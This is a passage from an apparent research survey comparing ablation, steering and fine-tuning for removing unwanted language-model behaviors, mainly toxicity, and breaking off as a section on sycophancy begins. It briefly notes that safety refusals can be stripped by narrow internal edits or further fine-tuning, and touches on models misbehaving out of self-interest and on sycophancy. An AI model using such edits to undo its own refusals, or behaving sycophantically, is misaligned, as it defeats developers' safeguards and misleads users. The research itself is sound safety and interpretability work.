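The stage at which a behavior arises may affect how many parts of the model produce it and what else those parts do. A behavior learned in pretraining could come from a small circuit that is easy to remove, or from one that useful skills also depend on. Changes made in post-training may be shallow and easy to undo, and a failure that appears only under distribution shift may have no circuit at all. These ideas lead to different predictions about ablation and fine-tuning, but researchers have barely tested them against each other.

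The predictions concern three properties of a removal. Efficacy is how much the unwanted behavior decreases, specificity is how little else changes, and durability is how well the result holds up under further training or on new inputs.

### Small circuits and shared circuits

If a behavior lowers the loss on many batches of text, gradient descent keeps strengthening the parts of the model that produce it. After trillions of tokens, a few specialized parts may produce most of the behavior. Researchers could then find and ablate those parts, so pretraining-adaptive behaviors should be easy to remove.

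Some pretrained abilities rely on relatively few parts of the model. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how the base model LLaMA-7B keeps track of objects. Their prompts list the contents of seven boxes, such as an apple in Box F, and end with "Box F contains the". When they kept 72 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and replaced the output of every other head with its average, accuracy stayed at 66%, compared with 14% for guessing. They left all the neuron layers running, so the full mechanism is larger than these 72 heads.

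Models don't always store what they learn in pretraining so compactly. *Moir* (2026) traces how three models recall facts, which they learn mostly in pretraining. Layers 8 to 17 of Qwen3-8B strongly affected recall, scoring above 0.8 on the paper's scale. In OLMo2-7B, layers 8 to 14 mattered most, but none scored much above 0.34. The paper takes this as a sign that Qwen stores facts in a concentrated way and OLMo spreads them out, although the band of important layers is no narrower in Qwen. If that is right, two models can learn the same kind of thing at the same stage and still differ in how easily it can be removed.

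A pretrained mechanism may also have backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) ablated neurons behind a model's verdicts and examined four other neurons that became more active in support of the lost verdict. All four did this in the base model as well as in the tuned one, so the backup did not originate in post-training. In one comparison, backup neurons restored 11% to 13% of the lost verdict in the base model and 6% to 9% in the tuned model. Backups of that size would reduce the effect of an ablation but not cancel it.

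Long training could also make a behavior hard to remove without side effects. Nothing in the pretraining objective keeps mechanisms separate, so an attention head that helps with one kind of text may come to help with many others. If so, removing a pretraining-adaptive behavior should also damage useful skills. Yona and colleagues would have caused such damage if they had simply switched off the neurons behind the repeated-word breakdown.

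Removing one ability from a model can damage a second ability more than removing the second damages the first. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied what models do when a prompt contradicts a fact they have memorized. They identified the attention heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B that matter most for following the prompt and for recalling facts. Ablating the prompt-following heads lowered the score of the expected answer, relative to its rival, by 6.76 points on the conflict task but only 0.35 on the recall task. Ablating the recall heads lowered it by 6.79 points on the recall task and 1.90 on the conflict task. The two sets shared none of their top eight heads, so even separate heads can contribute to the same task.

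A circuit can be small and still support other skills, so ablating it would suppress the behavior but also damage those skills (high efficacy, low specificity). Researchers who report only how much the behavior decreased can't distinguish this from a removal that leaves other skills intact. They also need to measure those skills and, ideally, the loss on pretraining text.

Fine-tuning can preserve skills that share the circuit, but it may leave the circuit in place. How likely that is depends on what fine-tuning does inside a model.

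### Fine-tuning as a change to existing mechanisms

Post-training starts from a model that already has many abilities, so it may mostly adjust existing mechanisms. In that case, the behaviors it adds should be easy to undo by editing the adjusted parts or by fine-tuning in the opposite direction.

Prakash and colleagues tested whether fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B still used the same 72 attention heads. One version was trained on users' conversations and two on arithmetic.

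| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original 72 heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Tuned on conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Tuned on arithmetic with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| Tuned on arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original heads recovered between 88% and 97% of the tuned models' accuracy, so fine-tuning kept the old mechanism. But those heads accounted for less than half of the 16-point improvement in the two arithmetic models. A search from scratch in those models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72. Fine-tuning had strengthened the old circuit and added about a hundred heads to it.

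In small models built for experiments, the change made by fine-tuning can be much shallower. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained models to count letters in a string, nearly always "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always appeared exactly one more time than "a", so a model could get the right answer by counting "a" and adding one. The researchers call this kind of small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count "a" and reduced accuracy on the new task.

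This happened when they fine-tuned with a learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, that was a hundredth of the pretraining average. At a tenth, fine-tuning sometimes damaged the old ability. Models that had counted "b" fairly often in pretraining were also less likely to rely on the shortcut, as long as it failed on some fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a thin wrapper, and this seems most likely when the learning rate is low and an old ability almost solves the new task.

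Gupta and Gupta looked for reuse in a more realistic case. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-1.5B in nine ways and measured how often it followed a prompt that contradicted its memory. Preference optimization had the largest effect, raising the rate from 59% to 96% on questions like those in its training data, yet seven of the eight most important attention heads were the same as before training. Supervised fine-tuning on conflicting examples also kept seven of the eight.

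Before training the model, the researchers computed the average difference between its internal vectors when it followed the prompt and when it answered from memory. Subtracting a multiple of this difference from the trained models' internal vectors largely reversed what the models had learned. The table shows how often each model followed the prompt on a separate set of questions. Before training, the original model did so 47% of the time.

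| Training | After subtracting a random vector of the same size | After subtracting the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preference optimization | 70% | 43% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on conflicts | 67% | 27% |

The 27% is well below the starting model's 47%, so the edit seems to have removed some of the original ability along with what training had added. The edited model also settled on neither source more often. If fine-tuning adds a separate wrapper around the original abilities, researchers can remove the wrapper and keep those abilities. Strengthening an old mechanism adds no separate part to remove, so researchers have to turn the mechanism down to the right level, which takes more care than switching it off.

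Gupta and Gupta's starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so their experiment doesn't show that these heads formed during pretraining. In *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), Pandere, Ranka and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models from three families on the same kind of conflict and found that tuning preserved the circuit. Tuning did make the models much more likely to reject a brief false statement, but not one that came in a coherent passage with evidence. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) likewise finds most of the heads behind sycophantic agreement in the base model.

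Some effects of post-training seem easy to change, either by editing the model's internals or by training it further. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes a side effect in the open model Apertus, which after post-training was worse at using information it still held internally. Joining the first eight layers of the base model to the upper layers of the tuned model produced a hybrid that did better on the test than either. In a separate training study, 2,000 examples were enough to shift the effect in either direction. However, swapping eight layers is a crude edit, and the paper leaves open whether the hybrid still follows instructions. Researchers have also removed refusal, which post-training strengthens, both by narrow internal edits and by further fine-tuning.

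Post-training sometimes does more than add a thin layer to a pretrained model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites evidence that some post-training methods give a model a new mechanism for refusing. According to the literature review in *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), one group found stronger and less concentrated activity in models after reinforcement learning, but weaker or inconsistent changes after preference optimization. If reinforcement learning spreads a behavior over more of the network, ablating a few parts should be less effective at removing it.

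Ablation and fine-tuning can also give very different results for the same behavior. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examines a model that had learned an unwanted behavior from examples that warned against it. Ablating four features (setting these patterns of internal activity to zero while the model ran) left the behavior at 88%. Fine-tuning the model with those features held at zero reduced it to 0%. The paper attributes the ablation result to other pathways compensating. Alternatively, the four features might have accompanied the behavior without causing it.

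If fine-tuning usually leaves old mechanisms in place, then using it to stop a pretraining-adaptive behavior may only suppress the behavior, which could return after further training. Ablating the mechanism would then last longer, as long as the model had no backup mechanisms and did not learn another way to do the same thing.

### Failures with no circuit to cut

Ablation can stop a behavior only if some part of the model produces it. Models fail on under-trained tokens and rarely practiced ciphers because they have learned too little about them, so ablation should do little and new training should help more. Tang and colleagues' repairs of faulty tokens fit this prediction, since fine-tuning worked much better than correcting neuron activations, but splitting the tokens differently worked better still.

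The prediction does not cover every failure that appears after a shift, since Yona and colleagues found editable neurons behind the repeated-word breakdown. Failing to find a circuit is weak evidence that none exists, because researchers may have searched the wrong kind of component.

### Does finding a mechanism show where to edit it?

All of these arguments assume that what researchers learn about a mechanism tells them how well an edit will work. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this for facts. They used causal tracing, which starts with a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, so that the model can no longer answer. It then restores the output of a few adjacent layers to what it was without the noise. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes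 back:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" falls from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.46, the tracing effect would be about 0.5.

Hase and colleagues edited 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Their main editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, edits to layer 6 should work best for facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was slightly negative at that layer (−0.13) and near zero at most others. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

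ROME's average scores were above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried other editing methods, and other tasks such as erasing a fact, which is closer to removing a behavior. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never explained more than another 3.2%. They suggest that an edit to one layer can override information the model has built up across many others.

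Causal tracing can also give unstable results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used it to find where a model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The result was layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt.

*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It compares editing layers chosen by causal tracing with always editing the last three. Tracing raised the success rate from 94.8% to 95.2%. On more detailed tests, it raised the score for generalization from 70.9% to 75.0% but lowered the score for leaving other knowledge unchanged, from 19.8% to 17.4%. The gains are small, and the last three layers may simply be a poor default.

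How well a fact's location predicts the best place to edit it can vary between models. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one. They located facts by causal tracing, by ablation and by a gradient-based method, and all three largely agreed. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing identified were also the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because editing also worked well in many later layers. Park and Jo compared average results for groups of layers, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so the high correlation in LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues' finding. Tracing may indicate roughly where a model handles facts in general without showing where to edit a particular one.

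Conversely, researchers take a successful edit as evidence that they have found the mechanism. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show how this inference can go wrong. They tried to make Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B, answer the TruthfulQA questions more truthfully. They picked the 16 attention heads whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones, and added a fixed vector to each head's output. This worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads, which seems to be good evidence that the chosen heads handle truthfulness.

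Wang and Veitch then used gradient descent to find the best edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning with no restriction on which heads to change, but so did editing many of the random sets. They also tried 24 single heads picked at random. Five of them worked equally well, and none of the five was especially good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

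An optimized edit of this kind is a narrow form of fine-tuning. It can add new information to the model's vectors, so it may work in many places. Ablation can only remove what a part contributes, so location probably matters more for ablation. In Liu and colleagues' work on math errors, for example, switching off rows of weights worked far less well when the search started from random rows. A fair test of circuit-level removal should therefore compare each ablation with similar ablations elsewhere in the model. Success with an optimized edit should not count as proof of a dedicated circuit.

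### Comparing removal by origin

No published study seems to have sorted unwanted behaviors by origin and then compared how well the same methods remove them. The closest is probably an experiment in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) on how well a desirable behavior survives. It used two versions of Qwen3-32B that another team had trained to reason from a philosophy of impermanence, which made the models less likely to misbehave out of self-interest in test scenarios. One version learned this from supervised fine-tuning alone, while the other was first trained on synthetic documents, a stage known as midtraining.

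De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both on ordinary questions unrelated to the philosophy, using Qwen's own answers. At its worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, while the midtrained version had lost 39%. This suggests that a behavior is harder to erase if the model begins learning it before fine-tuning. But the midtrained version had also received more training in total, and they did only one run of each and didn't try ablation.

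Jain and colleagues made a related comparison with small story-writing models. Models that had learned plot twists in pretraining, and then had them suppressed, returned to writing twists faster than a model new to twists learned to write them. A more direct test would teach the same behavior to copies of one model at different stages, with the same amount of training, and then try to remove it from each copy by both ablation and fine-tuning. Until someone runs that test, the arguments are best treated as the following predictions.

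| Argument | Behaviors it covers | Prediction for ablation | Prediction for fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady reward builds a small, dedicated circuit | Pretraining-adaptive | High efficacy from cutting a few parts | Suppresses the behavior but may leave the circuit in place |
| Useful skills share the circuit | Pretraining-adaptive | Low specificity, with damage to those skills | Better specificity if the examples cover the skills to keep |
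| Post-training makes a thin change to old mechanisms | Made in post-training | Clean removal of a separate wrapper, but some loss of the older ability if training strengthened it | High efficacy from a small number of examples |
| The failure has no circuit of its own | Shift-induced | Low efficacy | High efficacy on inputs like those in the new examples |

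## Can toxic text be cut out of a model, and does that beat fine-tuning?

Researchers can make a model's writing less toxic by cutting a few of its internal connections. But in the main experiment of this kind, the edited model still predicted toxic text almost as well as before. Fine-tuning reduced toxicity much further but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text that came after abuse. On newer models, the best edits lower toxicity more than standard preference training does, but they usually reduce general ability slightly more too.

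Toxic text is common enough on the web for pretraining to reward predicting it. *RealToxicityPrompts*, a 2020 study of toxic output from language models, used Google's Perspective classifier to estimate that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training text were toxic. When GPT-2 wrote 25 continuations of each opening, at least one was toxic for 48% of harmless openings and 88% of toxic ones. Blocking a list of swear words and slurs lowered these figures only to 43% and 81%.

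### Cutting connections in GPT-2

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, set out to remove behaviors that improve a model's performance in pretraining and make it worse in later use. They define a behavior as a distribution of texts, $D$, on which a model $M$ has a loss below some threshold $K$. Removing it means producing an edited model $M^*$ for which

$$L(M^*, D) > K \quad \text{and} \quad L(M^*, D') \le L(M, D')$$

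for every behavior $D'$ that has no texts in common with $D$. The left-hand condition is efficacy and the right-hand one is specificity. By this definition, a model that has lost its toxicity must predict toxic text badly, and it isn't enough for the model to stop writing it.

They tested the idea on GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads and 12 layers of neurons. The input to each of these parts is the sum of the outputs of earlier parts, so researchers can treat each output as arriving over its own connection. Counting the model's input and output, the graph has 158 nodes. These form 12,403 pairs, but 792 are pairs of heads in the same layer, which can't receive each other's output, so the graph has 11,611 connections, or edges.

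Cutting an edge stops one component's output from reaching one other component, while the rest of the model still receives it. If an attention head helps produce both insults and dialogue in novels, researchers may be able to cut only the path that leads to insults.

To choose the cuts, Li and colleagues gave every edge $e$ a weight $w_e$ between 0 and 1. If the edge runs from part A to part B, and A's output is $v_A$, then B receives

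$$w_e v_A + (1 - w_e)\mu_A ,$$

where $\mu_A$ is a fixed replacement value. As in Liu and colleagues' work on math errors, gradient descent adjusted only these switches, this time to lower

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}} + \lambda(t)\sum_e (1 - w_e) .$$

$L_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the loss on 10,000 samples from OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training text. $L_{\text{toxic}}$ is the loss on very toxic comments from 4chan, and the minus sign means training tries to raise it. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the toxic loss counts. The sum counts the cuts. Its multiplier $\lambda(t)$ is slightly negative at first, which encourages cutting, and then grows, so training has to restore edges it doesn't need to cut. (The paper prints $w_e$ instead of $1 - w_e$ in this sum. That is probably a typo, because it would encourage cutting late in training, the opposite of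 the stated purpose.) At the end, the researchers rounded every weight to 0 or 1.

In one version, the replacement value was zero, and training produced 12 cuts. In another, it was the part's average output, which is less likely to disrupt the parts that receive it, and training produced 84 cuts. The second version also used a smaller $\alpha$ (0.15 instead of 0.2), so comparing the results doesn't isolate the effect of the replacement value.

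Li and colleagues compared the cuts with three kinds of fine-tuning. Joint fine-tuning lowers $L_{\text{ordinary}} - \alpha L_{\text{toxic}}$ by changing the model's weights. Gradient ascent only raises the loss on toxic text. Task arithmetic starts by fine-tuning a copy of the model to be more toxic, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights $\theta$:

$$\theta^* = \theta - (\theta_{\text{toxic}} - \theta) .$$

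The table gives losses in nats per token. The toxicity column is the average score, from 0 to 1, that the classifier Detoxify gave the models' continuations of toxic prompts.

| Model | Loss on toxic text | Toxicity of writing | Loss on ordinary text | Loss on ordinary text after toxic text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.954 | 0.453 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| 12 edges cut | 5.027 | 0.328 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
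| 84 edges cut | 4.895 | 0.280 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Task arithmetic | 5.357 | 0.351 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 11.817 | 0.009 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
| Gradient ascent | 21.339 | 0.015 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

The paper's text gives the original model's toxicity as 0.458. On the prompts that had produced the most toxic writing, cutting 12 edges lowered the average score from 0.944 to 0.567, and cutting 84 lowered it to 0.441. The effect of the 12 cuts is large for such a small edit, though Li and colleagues did not compare it with cutting 12 edges at random. They say the 12 cuts beat task arithmetic on every measure, but their table shows that task arithmetic raised the loss on toxic text more.

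### Less toxic writing, similar predictions

The cuts hardly changed how well the model predicted toxic text. Its loss rose by 0.073 nats with 12 cuts and fell by 0.059 with 84. Li and colleagues also measured loss on just the toxic texts that the original model predicted with a loss below 5, which they counted as low. On these, the loss was 4.435 before editing, 4.486 after 12 cuts and 4.470 after 84. If $K$ is 5, neither edit removed the behavior by the paper's definition.

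An average can hide a larger change at a few important tokens. Suppose one token in 50 is a slur. If the cuts made every slur 38 times less probable and left all other predictions alone, the average loss would rise by only 0.073 nats, the same increase that the 12 cuts produced. Li and colleagues don't break the loss down by token, so their results can't show whether this happened. A small change in probability can also stop a toxic word from being the most probable next word, which matters much more for generating text than for predicting it.

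Joint fine-tuning easily passed the efficacy test, with a loss of 13.020 on the same texts. But it raised the loss on ordinary text after toxic text by 2.785 nats, so the model typically gave the right token about a sixteenth of the probability it had before. A chatbot trained this way might work well until a user pasted in an abusive message and asked for help replying to it.

The fine-tuned model had learned to avoid toxic text, much as Şahin and colleagues' model had learned to avoid copying. Its loss on toxic text was 11.8 nats, worse than the 10.8 nats it would get by guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Some of its very low toxicity score may also have come from producing incoherent text, since gradient ascent scored almost as well on toxicity despite ruining the model's ability to predict anything.

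Li and colleagues expected ablation to have an advantage over fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can change millions of weights, so a model can memorize the toxic examples it has to avoid and still predict other toxic text. Ablation only cuts edges, which limits how the model can change. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, cutting about 400 of 38,000 edges lowered accuracy on one digit from nearly perfect to 21%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the other digits fell only from 99% to 97%. Cutting edges can therefore remove a behavior almost completely, at least for a task this simple in a small network.

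### The price of each method

These losses also allow a rough version of the price test. If $q$ is the share of toxic text in pretraining, the change in average loss is

$$\text{price} = q\,\Delta L_{\text{toxic}} + (1-q)\,\Delta L_{\text{ordinary}} .$$

The table assumes that $q$ is 4.3%, as in GPT-2's training text, and gives the results in nats per token.

| Method | From toxic text | From ordinary text | Total price |
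| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 edges cut | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.018 |
| 84 edges cut | −0.003 | −0.080 | −0.083 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.173 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.295 | −0.023 | 0.272 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.705 | 10.549 | 11.254 |

The assumed share is probably too high, because the 4.3% includes documents much milder than the 4chan comments. If the share is 1%, the loss increase from joint fine-tuning falls to 0.045 nats, while the increase from the 12 cuts is still about 0.017.

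What the 12 cuts removed had done little to help the model predict toxic text in pretraining. GPT-2's predictions improved after the 84 cuts, more likely because choosing the cuts was itself a form of training on OpenWebText, which differs somewhat from GPT-2's original training text, than because the connections had been making its predictions worse. Joint fine-tuning made predictions worse, but the size of that change overstates how much pretraining rewarded toxicity, because the model learned to avoid toxic text.

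### How preference training avoids toxic text

Developers more often reduce toxicity with preference optimization. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied what one popular version, direct preference optimization (DPO), does inside GPT-2 Medium. DPO takes a prompt with a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, and lowers

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_+)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_+)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(y_-)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_-)}\right) .$$

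$P_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The loss falls as the preferred continuation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

Lee and colleagues made 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Training on about 6,000 of them lowered the average toxicity of GPT-2's writing from 0.453 to 0.208. (The starting score matches that of GPT-2 Small above only by coincidence, since Lee and colleagues used other prompts and another classifier.)

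To find out what had changed, they trained a probe to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal vectors, then looked for neurons that write a vector similar to the probe's. Many of these neurons promote swear words or insults. Subtracting the vector of just one of them from the last layer lowered toxicity to 0.305.

DPO left these neurons almost unchanged. Throughout the model, the weights before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. But the toxic neurons became less active because many small changes in earlier layers had shifted their inputs. Most of these changes came from neurons that were inactive on the toxic prompts. In GPT-2, an inactive neuron still outputs a small negative number, so it can contribute to the shift.

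After DPO, Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons respond to a wider range of vectors. Toxicity went back up to 0.458, while the loss on Wikipedia text stayed about the same. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the toxic parts of the model without removing them.

One of their examples shows how little the predictions need to change to stop a model from swearing. In the original model, the most probable word after "Holy" was a swear word. After DPO, that word still ranked fourth, behind "cow", "crap" and "Grail". A model that always writes its most probable token would stop swearing here, even though the swear word is still quite likely.

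*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, a 2026 replication study, describes earlier work that similarly concluded that supervised fine-tuning may suppress the activity of toxic parameters without changing them much.

Lee later helped correct part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether lower activation of toxic neurons explains DPO's effect. They set chosen neurons in the pre-DPO model to their average post-DPO activations and measured how far toxicity fell.

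| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | Only the 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 most toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but only about 3% in Llama. DPO made the contributions of 52% to 58% of all neurons less toxic. These neurons fall into four groups, depending on whether they write toward or away from the toxic direction and whether their activations are positive or negative. The remaining neurons became slightly more toxic, which canceled out part of the change.

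Lee and colleagues' main conclusion mostly holds. DPO makes tiny changes and leaves the toxic neurons in place. But reducing those neurons' activation is a small part of how DPO works, especially in newer models, so a list of the most toxic neurons is a poor guide to what researchers would need to cut.

### Removing directions instead of neurons

In *Projecting Out the Malice*, Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with ablation. Switching off the 500 most toxic neurons lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.04 in a small Qwen3 model. Neurons that look harmless can still combine to produce a toxic direction, sometimes because a negative activation reverses the pattern a neuron writes.

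Duan and colleagues therefore removed the toxic directions from everything the neurons write. They ran 500 pairs of toxic and harmless sentences through the model and found the main directions in which the outputs of each layer differed. They kept the directions that most strongly promoted words on a list of obscenities, then combined them into a small set of perpendicular directions $u_1, \dots, u_r$, each of length 1. Finally, they edited the neurons' output weights $W$:

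$$W_{\text{clean}} = \left(I - \sum_{j=1}^{r} u_j u_j^{\top}\right) W .$$

Here $I$ leaves a vector unchanged, and the sum picks out the part of it that lies along the toxic directions. After the edit, no combination of neurons in the edited layers can write along those directions, but attention heads still can because the edit does not change them.

This is the most useful recent comparison with standard fine-tuning because it covers several models much newer than GPT-2. The table gives toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and the change in loss. Duan and colleagues report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so the last two columns show their figures converted to nats.

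| Model | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edit | Loss change, DPO | Loss change, edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 | 0.392 | 0.253 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 | 0.292 | 0.214 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.427 | 0.275 | 0.245 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 | 0.291 | 0.228 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

The edit led to lower toxicity than DPO on all four models, but it also raised the loss more. Supervised fine-tuning left toxicity higher than either method, at 0.368 to 0.416.

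Duan and colleagues also ran the control that the GPT-2 experiment lacked, removing the same number of random directions. This hardly affected toxicity, and on every model it raised the loss more than removing the toxic directions did. On Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose from 10.60 to 13.83 when random directions were removed and to 11.38 when toxic ones were. This is some evidence against the idea that toxicity and useful skills rely on the same mechanisms, since the toxic directions seem to matter less to the model's other work than random ones do.

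The DPO baseline may have been weak, though, because Duan and colleagues trained it on 2,000 pairs, far fewer than Yang and colleagues had available. On Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues' DPO cut toxicity by 51%, compared with 36% for Duan and colleagues' DPO and 43% for the edit. But Yang and colleagues' DPO also raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 0.75 nats, so more training would not necessarily have made DPO the better choice.

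Comparing methods at only one setting each can mislead, because most methods can reach lower toxicity by producing worse writing. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads most responsible for toxicity in Llama-3-8B and steered them by adding a fixed vector to each head's output. On one test, steering 36 heads lowered toxicity from 0.475 to 0.364, with almost no change in perplexity. Steering 72 heads twice as strongly lowered it to 0.011, but perplexity more than doubled and the average fluency rating fell from 1.47 to 0.45. On another test, steering 36 heads lowered toxicity from 0.250 to 0.183, while fine-tuning the heads without steering them lowered it only to 0.220 at best. They did not compare either method with fine-tuning the whole model.

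Someone who only wants a less toxic chatbot may not need to change the weights. Duan and colleagues also tested a method in which the model checks its own answers. On Qwen3-8B, this gave a toxicity score of 0.243, slightly better than the edit, and left perplexity almost unchanged. But the model itself stays just as toxic, so this method doesn't help anyone who wants the behavior removed.

### Fine-tuning the internal vectors

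The method closest to Li and colleagues' idea of removal is a form of fine-tuning. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) attached a small classifier to the model's last layer and trained it to tell from each token's vector whether the token came from a toxic or a harmless continuation. They trained the model to make the classifier fail, while penalizing any change in the model's predictions on the harmless continuations.

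Editing GPT-2 Small raised its perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8, an increase of 1.36 nats. That is about 19 times the increase from Li and colleagues' 12 cuts, although the toxic texts were different. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose only from 28.0 to 28.2. If 4.3% of pretraining text were toxic, average loss would rise by about 0.065 nats, nearly all of it from toxic text. We would expect this pattern if the edit removed a behavior that pretraining rewarded and left the rest of the model's behavior alone.

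The model's own writing also became less toxic, with its toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts falling from 0.512 to 0.191. On Gemma 2B, the method lowered toxicity from 0.486 to 0.215, compared with 0.244 for DPO, and scores on a general knowledge exam did not fall. Sepahvand and colleagues found that their method changed the neurons most closely aligned with toxicity more than DPO did, and that it mainly affected toxic tokens. Fine-tuning can therefore be quite precise if the training objective rewards precision, even when no one chooses which parts of the model to change.

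The objective also matters in milder forms of preference training. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, a 2025 study of DPO, compares judging toxicity during training with a classifier applied to the model's text and with probes applied to its internal vectors. The classifier lowered the rate of toxic output from 0.23 to 0.11, while the probes lowered it to 0.14 or 0.15. After training with a single probe, a newly trained probe could still detect toxicity with a score of 0.926, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

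### More toxic pretraining, easier removal

If pretraining builds a dedicated mechanism for behavior it steadily rewards, models trained on more toxic text should be easier to detoxify. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested billion-parameter models trained on varying amounts of 4chan text, and the results support this prediction up to a point. The table gives toxicity from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about minority groups. Steering adds a vector to the outputs of 30 attention heads to push the model away from toxicity.

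| Treatment | Toxicity, clean text only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean text only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan data was more toxic before treatment, but after any of the treatments it was less toxic than the model trained only on clean text. Weak steering achieved this while barely increasing the loss. The 4chan data helped steering less when it made up more than 10% of the training data.

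The proposed explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity along directions it also uses for other things, so suppressing toxicity disturbs those too. In a toy model, features overlapped less with other features as they became more common in training. In the larger models, probes recognized toxicity slightly better when the models had been trained on 4chan data. That fits the explanation but doesn't directly measure how much toxicity overlaps with useful skills.

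More exposure to toxic text in pretraining did not consistently make internal edits work better than fine-tuning. For the model pretrained on 4chan data, weak steering beat DPO on ToxiGen, but DPO beat weak steering on RealToxicityPrompts, scoring 13.0 against 20.1 (lower is better). DPO won there even though its preference data was general and did not target toxicity.

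## Where does sycophancy come from?

Sycophancy means giving way to a user's view or objection when the evidence doesn't support it. It includes at least two behaviors with different origins. Base models already lean toward an answer suggested in the prompt, so that tendency comes from pretraining. Dropping a correct answer because the user asks "Are you sure?" seems to arise mostly in post-training, often before developers train on human preferences. Preference training can strengthen or weaken sycophancy, depending on which answers the reward favors.

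### An early disagreement

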